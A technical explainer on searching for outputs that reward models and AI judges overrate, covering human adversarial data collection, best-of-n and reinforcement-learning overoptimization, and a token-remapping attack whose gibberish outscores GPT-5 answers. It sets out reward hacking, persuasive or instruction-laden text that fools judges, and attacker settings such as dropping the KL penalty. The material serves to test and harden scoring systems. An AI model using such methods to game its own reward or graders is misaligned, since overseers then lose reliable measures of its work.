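# Adversarial search for outputs that reward models overrate

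## What reward models do and why their errors are searched for

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The score should be higher for responses that a person would judge to be better. Developers use reward models to train language models because training requires far more judgments than people could supply. In robotics and simulated control, the function scores a stretch of behavior instead of a text. Reward models make mistakes, and the most harmful kind is a high score for a bad output. Adversarial search means deliberately looking for such outputs before they turn up in a training run.

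The search is possible because the reward model is separate from the policy, the model or agent that produces the outputs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed this separation. The reward model learns what to achieve from human feedback, and the policy learns how to achieve it by producing outputs that the reward model scores higher. Developers can then check which of the two is at fault when something goes wrong, and they can freeze the reward model and test it alone. The proposal assumed that a model can learn a user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". How much accuracy is sufficient depends on how the scores are used.

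### Training and use

The training data are comparisons. A labeler sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The usual recipe, which Lambert (2025) sets out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a small output layer to a language model so that it returns one number r for each response. It then applies the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a labeler prefers response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

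P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeler's choice. If the preferred response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. Swapping the scores lowers the probability to 0.31, raises the loss to 1.17, and makes the gradient for each score a little more than twice as large.

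The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. A reward model's scores therefore have no fixed zero, and a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt. The preferred response only has to be better than the other response in its pair, so it may still be incorrect. The loss also doesn't directly constrain the scores of responses unlike those in the training data.

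Once trained, the reward model serves as a filter or as a training signal. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the top one. The policy itself does not change. Reinforcement learning does change it: the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. To stop the policy from drifting too far, developers usually subtract a penalty and maximize

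average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref a frozen copy from before this training. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the log-probability under π minus the log-probability under π_ref. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part; β sets its price. Lambert derives the policy that maximizes this objective exactly. It gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), so each response starts from its old probability and gains or loses exponentially with its score.

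### Whole answers, single steps and judges

For mathematics and other reasoning tasks, an outcome reward model estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. Users of a process reward model combine the step scores by taking their mean or minimum. Outcome training labels depend only on the final answer, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer counts as a success. Step labels record whether a step is correct, not whether it helps solve the problem, so a series of true but useless steps can score well.

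A judge is a language model that receives written instructions to grade or compare responses and replies in text. Opinions differ on how well judges perform. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that reward models that generate their verdicts as text generalize better to unfamiliar data than those that output only a score. Lambert notes that judges tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on reward model benchmarks.

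Judges can be searched for errors in the same way. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), one model writes medical tasks, each with a rubric whose criteria are worth between −10 and 10 points. An adversary then writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. If that answer still wins after the rubric is repaired, the adversary has found a new loophole.

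### What counts as an overrated output

Because no score is high in itself, the definition needs two responses. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, count an attack as successful when it yields responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x such that

R(x, y₁) > R(x, y₂) while R_gold(x, y₁) < R_gold(x, y₂)

Here R is the target (the reward model under test), R_gold is true quality, and y₁ is the overrated output. Nobody can compute true quality directly, so controlled experiments substitute a stronger "gold" reward model, and elsewhere people or judges approximate it.

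This condition is easy to meet by itself. A reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly still overrates an output in one pair out of ten, so finding one takes no search, and the error hardly matters when the two responses are nearly equal in quality. Bukharin and colleagues therefore added a stricter test for their controlled experiments. It requires y₁ to score above the starting policy's average on the target, but more than 1.96 standard deviations below the policy's average on the gold model. They describe this as the bottom 5%, though for a normal distribution it is nearer 2.5%. An older attack that swaps words for synonyms met the looser condition on 18.8% of test prompts and the stricter one on none.

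The strict test also identifies which of the two scores is wrong. A misordered pair alone does not show whether y₁ scores too high (a false positive) or y₂ scores too low (a false negative). The difference matters because the optimizer selects and reinforces bad responses that score too high, whereas if a good response scores too low, another good response usually takes its place. False negatives do harm when they cover a whole class of good answers, since training then steers the policy away from that class, but they do not draw the policy toward anything bad in particular.

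### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

The standard check on a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. That accuracy is an average over a fixed set of responses, whereas an optimizer searches for the responses the reward model scores highest.

An invented case shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that one response in 200 is worthless, that the scorer places these worthless responses above everything else, and that it orders all other pairs perfectly. A random pair comes out wrong only when it contains exactly one worthless response, which happens 1% of the time (2 × 0.005 × 0.995). The scorer is 99% accurate. A single response is worthless with probability 0.5%, but best-of-n returns a worthless one whenever the n samples include any at all:

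| Samples per prompt | Chance that the top-scoring response is worthless |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

A scorer with the opposite error places the best response in every 200 at the very bottom and orders the rest perfectly. Its top response out of 1,000 is nearly always excellent, but its accuracy is also 99%, so we can't use accuracy to tell the two scorers apart.

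Reinforcement learning can reach much rarer flaws. Suppose one response in a million is worthless but scores 5 points higher than the rest, which all score the same. A test set of 10,000 pairs has about a 2% chance of containing even one of these worthless responses. By the formula for the ideal policy, training with β = 0.5 multiplies their odds by e^10, about 22,000, so they make up 2% of the output. Halving β raises their share to 99.8%. These figures assume perfect optimization, and a real run reaches them only if the flaw appears in its samples. Still, the penalty only discourages such responses, and a large enough error in the score outweighs it.

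Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones from the same task. Testing on held-out pairs detects overfitting. In over-optimization, the policy does get better at earning the score, but quality falls because the score measures it imperfectly.

Program-writing is a simple real example because unit tests act as a scorer with only two values, pass and fail. Suppose a system resamples until a program passes, and the tests pass every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If the model writes a correct program 20% of the time, 83% of accepted programs are correct. On a hard problem where it succeeds 1% of the time, only 17% are, and allowing more attempts does not raise that figure. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) modeled wrong programs as a loss and found that the expected benefit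 peaks after very few samples and then declines. When the loss from returning a wrong program was ten times the gain from a right one, the best number of samples was zero for almost all the models. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed on three coding benchmarks that the false positive rate is correlated with the accuracy of the model writing the programs, so it is not a fixed property of the tests.

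Learned reward models show a similar gap. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled many solutions per problem and compared the share of problems with at least one correct solution to the share for which a reward model's top pick was correct. The paper describes its selection methods as performing poorly, the reward model in particular. Whenever a wrong solution outscored a correct one for the same problem, the reward model had overrated the wrong solution in the sense defined above.

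Higher accuracy also does not reliably lead to a better-trained policy, though accuracy still has some value. In experiments for *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models, correlated negatively with how much a language model improved when trained with each reward model. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts predicted this improvement better. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that, on 12 simulated control tasks, reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences produced policies that performed similarly.

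*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examines a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. The reward model gave reference answers written by GPT-5 an average score of 17.48 and random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) an average of −3.42, so testing it with random nonsense would have revealed no problem. The team then trained another model to seek high scores from it. That model produced nonsense that scored 43.78 on average, and all 800 samples scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

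### An early proposal

The idea of using a searcher to find errors in a reward function goes back at least to 2016. In that year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues) described reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. The causes listed in the paper include a learned reward function with "pathologically high values along at least one dimension" and Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

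"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) noted that the learning system is usually a potentially powerful agent, while the reward function is a static object that cannot respond to attempts to game it. The paper proposed making the reward function an agent too, one that explores and looks for situations that the system rates as high in reward but a human labels as low. The checking agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks. That condition remains awkward, because a search weaker than the eventual training run can miss errors that training will find. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper did not implement the proposal, and that relying on human annotators as it suggested would be expensive and difficult.

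### The choices behind any search

An attacker (the person, model or algorithm doing the searching) must first choose the exact version of the reward model to target, and normally freezes it. Some attackers see only scores, while others can also compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the score. Zhang and colleagues used only scores, so their method would also work on a reward model whose internals are hidden.

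The outputs a search is allowed to try largely determine what kind of flaw it can find. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed remapping of tokens to turn their attacker's text into non-language, and they dropped the KL penalty, so nothing kept the attacker close to ordinary prose. A search limited to fluent answers would have missed those strings, but its results would look more like what a policy writes in practice. The choice of prompts also matters, because a flaw may appear on only some requests. Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested it on 100 different ones. If a search finds nothing, that result is hard to interpret without knowing the search budget, which includes the number of queries and training steps.

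Finally, the quality check provides evidence, other than the target's score, that an output is bad. A glance is enough for gibberish. Checking a fluent answer with a subtle mistake can take more work than the search, and if the check relies on another reward model, it may share the target's errors.

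## Asking people to write examples that fool a model

Before anyone automated the search for overrated outputs, researchers paid people to find errors in classifiers, models that sort text into a few categories. A writer edits a text while watching the model's score, until the model misclassifies it. Other people confirm the error, and the researchers retrain the model on these examples and repeat the search on the new version. Automated attacks on reward models use the same loop but replace the writer, and often the people who check, with software.

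### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, applied the procedure to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely true, definitely false or neither. A worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, received a passage and one of the three labels, and wrote a statement to fit. The worker then saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model picked the assigned label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model picked a different label, two other people labeled the statement, and a third broke any tie. The team discarded statements when the writer's and checkers' labels could not be reconciled, and paid a bonus only for errors that the checkers confirmed.

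The first target was BERT, a language model from 2018. Later targets were groups of RoBERTa models, which were stronger and also trained on data from the earlier rounds. The team picked one model from the group at random for each attempt so that writers could not exploit a single model's quirks.

| Round | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Mean tries per passage | Mean time per confirmed error |
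|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 s |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 s |
| 3, all passages | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 s |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 s |

The third round added news, fiction and other sources, so its Wikipedia examples are the fair comparison with the first two rounds. Checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in round 1 but only 47% of those in the round 3 Wikipedia examples. A drop is expected, since a better model leaves fewer real errors to find while writers keep making mistakes of their own. Without the checking, the model would have been trained on wrong or disputed labels for about half of the later apparent errors.

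Retraining on the second round's data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on that round's test set from 19% to 44%, but hardly changed its accuracy on the standard benchmarks. Guessing would score 33%. RoBERTa started below that partly because the test set contains only statements that had fooled a model of that kind.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public web platform that also covered question answering, sentiment and hate speech. On those three tasks, between 34% and 44% of the examples were confirmed model errors. In the sentiment project, workers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied examples than workers who started from nothing. Kiela and colleagues also warned of cyclical progress, in which writers concentrate on the newest weakness and an old one returns when the model is retrained. They recommended testing each new model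 on examples from all earlier rounds.

An Adversarial NLI example was estimated to cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for an example in two ordinary datasets, and the gap was expected to widen as models improved. This raises the question of whether the same effort would be better spent on ordinary examples.

### Whether the examples are worth the money

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a randomized trial in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool the model BERT, questions that would fool another model, ELECTRA, or questions with no model present. Everyone saw the same pool of Wikipedia passages and earned $0.75 for five questions. Workers facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so fooling it five times doubled their pay. The trial involved 984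 people, 741 of them as writers, and the project cost about $50,000 over seven months, including pilot studies.

Training on adversarial questions helped mainly on other adversarial questions. On three test sets that earlier researchers had collected in the same way, RoBERTa did 6 to 10 percentage points better after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. On other datasets, ordinary questions usually worked better. When the team trained BERT, ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of 12 outside datasets, by more than 10 points on six of them.

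When workers wrote questions to fool a model, a random sample of all their questions usually made better training data than the questions that succeeded. The successful questions were a skewed selection. In evaluation sets of equal size, 50 of the questions that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary questions. BERT was probably good at questions about dates, and pay per success gave workers who noticed this a reason to stop asking them.

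Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that a single round was too short a trial. They had three separate groups of workers write statements for natural language inference over 20 rounds, using just ten passages. The first group wrote without a model, the second against a fixed model, and the third against a model that the team retrained after every round. Each group produced 550 statements per round. The test set was about 1,000 statements that researchers had written without a model.

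The model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate for the first four rounds, but its accuracy then leveled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the third group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, and the model trained on fixed-model data fell between them. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still judged adversarial examples better value in the long run. The final model reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people.

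The two results are consistent if adversarial examples help only when they are numerous and varied. Writers who face a changing model have to keep finding new ways to fool it, and the third group's statements were the most varied and complex. But the data covered only ten passages, with about 700 examples each, and the three kinds of data did about equally well on two outside test sets. A general-purpose reward model has to score answers to almost any request, so its setting is closer to that of the randomized trial.

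### The injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used a classifier more like a reward model, because it scored and filtered a language model's outputs. The language model continued fan fiction by one sentence. The classifier estimated the probability that the sentence described an injury to a character, and the system resampled until that probability was below a threshold. An injury that the classifier missed corresponds to an output that a reward model overrates.

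Contractors typed in a story and a continuation, which they could submit once the estimated probability of an injury fell below 5%, as long as they believed the text still described one. Ziegler and colleagues let them write sentences that the language model would almost never produce, partly for convenience and partly because a future AI system might deliberately look for gaps in a filter. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased the collected examples into another 12,514.

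The team then built tools for the contractors. Clicking on a word opened a list of plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the classifier's score. Yellow highlighting marked the words to which the score was most sensitive, which the software worked out from the gradient. In effect the software proposed each step of an automated attack, and the person made sure that the injury survived the edit. Separate pairs of labelers, with a third to break ties, checked the final batch of finds. The average time per confirmed find, with 95% confidence intervals, was as follows:

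| | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 20 min (16–24) | 44 min (31–67) |
| With tools | 13 min (12–14) | 26 min (24–29) |

Training on all the collected examples therefore doubled the work needed to find a failure, but a contractor with the tools still needed less than half an hour.

The error rate on ordinary text did not change. Among 100,033 new story continuations, 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier missed two of these, and the adversarially trained versions missed two or three. The misses were this rare mostly because of a very strict threshold, which rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury, including roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. With so few misses, the test could not have detected an improvement.

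Searching for failures is much faster than sampling at random. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about 0.003% of the sentences that passed the original filter still contained an injury, so finding one by random sampling would take more than 30,000 labels on average. A contractor with the tools found one in 13 minutes. Human search is still slow, however. About 3,000 of the tool-assisted training examples were confirmed injuries, and at 13 to 22 minutes each, they would have taken roughly 660 to 1,100 hours.

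### A correction, and what went wrong

The first version of the paper, from May 2022, reported that the tools gave a tenfold speed-up. That figure came from an informal test with one contractor, who wrote a confirmed example every 20 minutes with the tools and only one in three and a half hours without them. The final version replaced the figure with the measurements above, which show a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.7 times.

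The team also said publicly that its first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had neither lowered the failure rate on random samples nor eliminated flagrant failures. Using the tools, one researcher took about 40 minutes to write a passage describing an explicit death that the trained classifier rated as 0.10% likely to contain an injury. The classifier had barely learned from the attacks. At an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it still passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples held out from training.

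The instructions caused much of the trouble. Contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way was to make the injury faint. At the start of the tool-assisted collection, labelers confirmed 40% of submissions, were unsure about 30% and rejected 30%. With feedback, the confirmed share rose to 70%, but many of those examples were still borderline. In a sample of ten examples that fooled the fully trained classifier, the worst only implied that a character's father had died earlier. The team also concluded that it should have retrained the classifier far more often. It retrained only once while contractors were using the tools, and many contractors had settled on a few tricks that kept working.

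### From class labels to preferences

Several of these practices carry over to reward models with little change. Someone other than the writer should confirm each find before the writer gets a bonus, and the target should change often enough that old tricks stop earning money. Based on the injury project, the bonus should also depend on how bad the output is, since a flat payment for every success brings in marginal cases.

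The definition of success is harder to transfer to reward models. A classifier's output can be compared with a correct label, and a probability below 5% means the same thing for every text. A reward model's score has no fixed zero, so a writer needs a second answer whose score they can try to beat. For a related reason, Kiela and colleagues restricted their platform to tasks with checkable answers. They noted that it is harder to establish that a model has been fooled when the task is to generate text, and suggested turning such tasks into multiple choice or asking annotators whether an output is good enough.

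Preferences also make the borderline problem worse. Labelers were often unsure even about the fairly concrete question of whether a sentence described an injury, and they will probably disagree more about which of two competent answers is better. A writer paid for each reversal would earn the most by writing near-ties, where errors matter least in training.

People also search close to ordinary language, so they are unlikely to write the strings of nonsense that Zhang and colleagues obtained by training a model against the score. Their examples are therefore easier to read and learn from, but they leave most possible outputs unexplored. In newer work, people more often check the examples than write them. For Bukharin and colleagues, four annotators judged 50 samples per attack method without knowing which method had produced each response.

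### People against judges

Judges are easier for people to fool because they process instructions and arguments as well as the answer itself. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) describes a competition on Kaggle, a machine learning contest site, in which participants wrote short essays to make individual judges on a panel give inflated scores that departed from the consensus. The winning essay combined long, obscure words with a direct instruction to the judge. The contest measured success by how much the judges disagreed, which takes little compute and no human checker. But disagreement shows only that at least one judge is wrong, and an essay that fooled all the judges equally would have earned nothing.

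*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) avoids the problem of confirmation by adding persuasive language to flawed solutions without changing their content. The added language, based on seven strategies inspired by Aristotle, did not repair the flaws, so any rise in the score was an error. Every judge tested was notably vulnerable. Combining several strategies strengthened the effect, and in side-by-side comparisons persuasive language overturned correct rankings.

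*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reduced the human contribution to a written list of tricks. Researchers described categories of bad answer, and a generator wrote the examples. Responses in one category replace the answer with impressive jargon, those in another use needless mathematics to hide that there is no answer, and those in a third give sound reasoning but then choose the wrong option. Some generated responses contained the correct answer by accident, so the researchers added a quality-control stage and simple automatic checks to remove them.

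## Optimizing outputs against a frozen reward model

The simplest automated search replaces the human writer with an optimizer, such as best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The attacker freezes the reward model, generates outputs that raise the score it gives, and tracks a separate measure of quality. If the score keeps rising while quality falls, the search is producing overrated outputs. The attacker doesn't have to guess beforehand what the flaw will look like.

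### Best-of-n sampling

In a best-of-n search, the attacker samples N responses to each prompt from an ordinary policy, scores them all with the target reward model and the quality measure, and sorts them by the target's score.

One pool of N scored responses gives the average quality of the best-of-n winner for every n smaller than N. When the responses are ranked from lowest to highest score, the i-th response has the top score in C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) possible groups of n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average is the sum of each response's quality multiplied by that fraction.

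The usual measure of how hard best-of-n pushes is its KL divergence from the original policy:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, let u be the fraction of the policy's responses that score lower than a given response. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of n samples, u has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Ten samples give 1.4 nats, 1,000 give 5.9 and 60,000 give 10.0, so each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples.

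Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. In their example, a policy has two equally likely answers. Always choosing the better one moves the policy by log 2, or 0.69 nats, so best-of-n can never move it further, although the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the policy rarely repeats a response within the n samples, which is normal for long free text but not for one-word answers.

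### The gold reward model experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, in place of human labelers. It scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labeled as preferred. The team used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized responses against a small model and tracked the gold score.

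With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the average gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Here a sets the early gain, b sets how strongly further optimization reduces it, and both depend on the reward model. The team found the formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start of training.

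Take a = 1 and b = 0.2 as illustrative values for best-of-n. The peak is at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples:

| Samples | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Best-of-n is a slow way to reach a reward model's worst errors. A search that stopped at 100 samples would show only improvement. Even at 60,000 samples, less than a tenth of the gain is lost, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion samples.

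The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, or a KL of 20 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect, because each update starts from the previous policy and the drift accumulates. KL is therefore a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between the two methods. When they plotted gold score against the small model's score instead, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

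Random noise in the score can't explain the decline. Suppose the score equals quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The expected gain in quality is then the gain in score multiplied by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, quality still rises by half of every gain in score. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline in quality mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For an attacker, falling quality is therefore stronger evidence of a systematic flaw than a widening gap between score and quality, which may be only noise.

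Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so they withstood optimization better. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can differ from them. For a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 responses and a description of a tornado highest among 100. It gave the tornado 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the gold model gave them −0.34 and 0.48, so the tornado answer was overrated long before a typical average curve would turn down. With 30,000 samples, the highest-scoring response was a pothole. The gold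 model also makes errors, since it scored the pothole at 0.55, above the correct answer.

### What later work confirmed and revised

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) avoided the problem of a fallible gold model by using questions with checkable answers. As the number of samples grew to 512, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. With a weak enough reward model, accuracy can therefore fall steeply within a few hundred samples.

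Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model design with judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. A large judge, gpt-oss-120b, graded responses from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller judges on its grades. When the smaller judges graded without reasoning first, every policy trained against them over-optimized. Most earned the maximum grade of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their grades from the large judge fell. Increasing the size of the smaller judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this fall and raised the peak before it.

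Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is large and p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only about 37%. In experiments over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak gain grew roughly with √(log M). For the smallest reward models, log M fitted almost as well, but M and √M did not. The result suggests that a developer should increase the KL budget only in line with log(pM). An attacker should push past that point, where the data no longer support further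 gains.

A rise and then a fall is one of four patterns that Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The others are steady improvement, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. They compare the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the most. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n never does harm if the score equals true quality plus a constant.

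Average quality can change direction more than once as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that it does so at most once for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose that responses are good only if their scores fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles or between the 99.85th and 99.95th. Best-of-n then returns a good response 20% of the time at n = 2, 1.6% at n = 10, 38% at n = 1,000 and 0.7% at n = 10,000. An attacker who sees quality recover therefore can't assume that it won't fall again as the search continues.

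The general pattern matters more than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d. Averages also miss the high-scoring outputs that an attacker most needs to see. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the outcome of training depends on how accurate the reward model is among high-quality responses, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that comparing mean scores misses disagreements at the high end. An attacker should therefore read the top-scoring outputs as well as plot the curve.

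### Reinforcement learning and its settings

Best-of-n can return only what the original policy is likely to write. A particular string of 50 tokens, each with a 10% chance, would turn up on average once in 10^50 samples. Reinforcement learning can reach such a string in stages if partial versions of it raise the score.

A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of responses to a prompt, often eight, and the target scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The optimizer then makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. The loop repeats with the updated policy. Reward model scores have no fixed zero, but this doesn't matter because GRPO uses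 only differences within a group. The same loop works against process reward models.

A KL penalty keeps the search roughly to what normal training would find, and removing it lets the search reach extreme outputs. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like stopping training early, since the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it. They warned that this result could be sensitive to other settings. Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not prevent over-optimization against judges that gave grades without reasoning.

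A KL penalty also fails in theory if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls slowly. Moving 1% of a policy's output onto responses that were originally one in a million raises the KL divergence by only about 0.08 nats. If those responses score 1,000 points too high, the average score rises by 10. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that under heavy-tailed error, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, which the penalty does help with.

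Turning the penalty off can end the search early. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trained a model to write database queries, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps without a penalty. Accuracy then leveled off, but with a small penalty early in training it kept improving. The reward came from running the queries, not from a reward model, but a search against a reward model has the same problem if it loses its variety. By contrast, in *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write programs for graphics processors, even a small penalty made the reward plateau. Limiting the size of the gradient instead kept the model from drifting into repetitive nonsense.

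A higher learning rate reaches high scores in fewer steps, but it can damage the policy or commit it to the first trick that works. With a very low rate, the training budget may run out before the policy finds anything. Liu et al. and Zhang et al. both used a rate of 10⁻⁶.

A limit on output length rules out every exploit longer than the limit. A higher limit takes more computation and lets the policy exploit a preference for long answers, which Gao and colleagues had seen in other experiments.

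An attacker should keep training past the point where quality peaks, which is where a developer who wants a useful policy would stop, and should save samples throughout. Some exploits appear late. When Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges that reasoned before grading, grades from the large judge rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster as the policies learned an exploit. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, so a team trying to save money could easily have stopped before the exploit appeared.

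### The Token Mapping Perturbation Attack

Zhang and colleagues call the search that produced their gibberish the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack. Language models represent each token by a number, and a fixed mapping replaces the numbers that the attacker writes with other tokens. Each training step works as follows:

1. The attacker writes eight responses to each of 64 prompts, up to 2,048 tokens long.
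2. The software remaps the tokens of each response, turning readable text into nonsense.
3. The target scores the nonsense as an answer to the original prompt.
4. GRPO, with no KL penalty, uses those scores to update the attacker's probabilities for the tokens it originally wrote.

The attacker can therefore start from sequences it finds likely, even though the target receives text that no ordinary policy would write. The team tried two mappings. One kept the token numbers unchanged between an attacker and a target with different vocabularies, so the same number stood for different text in each. The other randomly shuffled a shared vocabulary once, before training.

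The main target, the RewardBench 2 leader, uses a Llama language model. The team also attacked a related reward model built on Qwen. The percentages give the share of attack responses that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt:

| | Llama target | Qwen target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers, mean score | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens, mean score | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Different vocabularies, mean score | +33.64 (97.6%) | +16.86 (97.9%) |
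| Shuffled vocabulary, mean score | +43.78 (100%) | +14.81 (92.9%) |

The high scores came from patterns that the attacker learned. The random-token baseline shows that the reward model doesn't give high scores to all unfamiliar text. It also rules out length alone as the cause, because the random strings were also 2,048 tokens long. The mapping alone didn't produce the high scores either. Before training, shuffled responses to the Llama target averaged −18.15, well below random tokens, and about 1% of them beat the GPT-5 answers.

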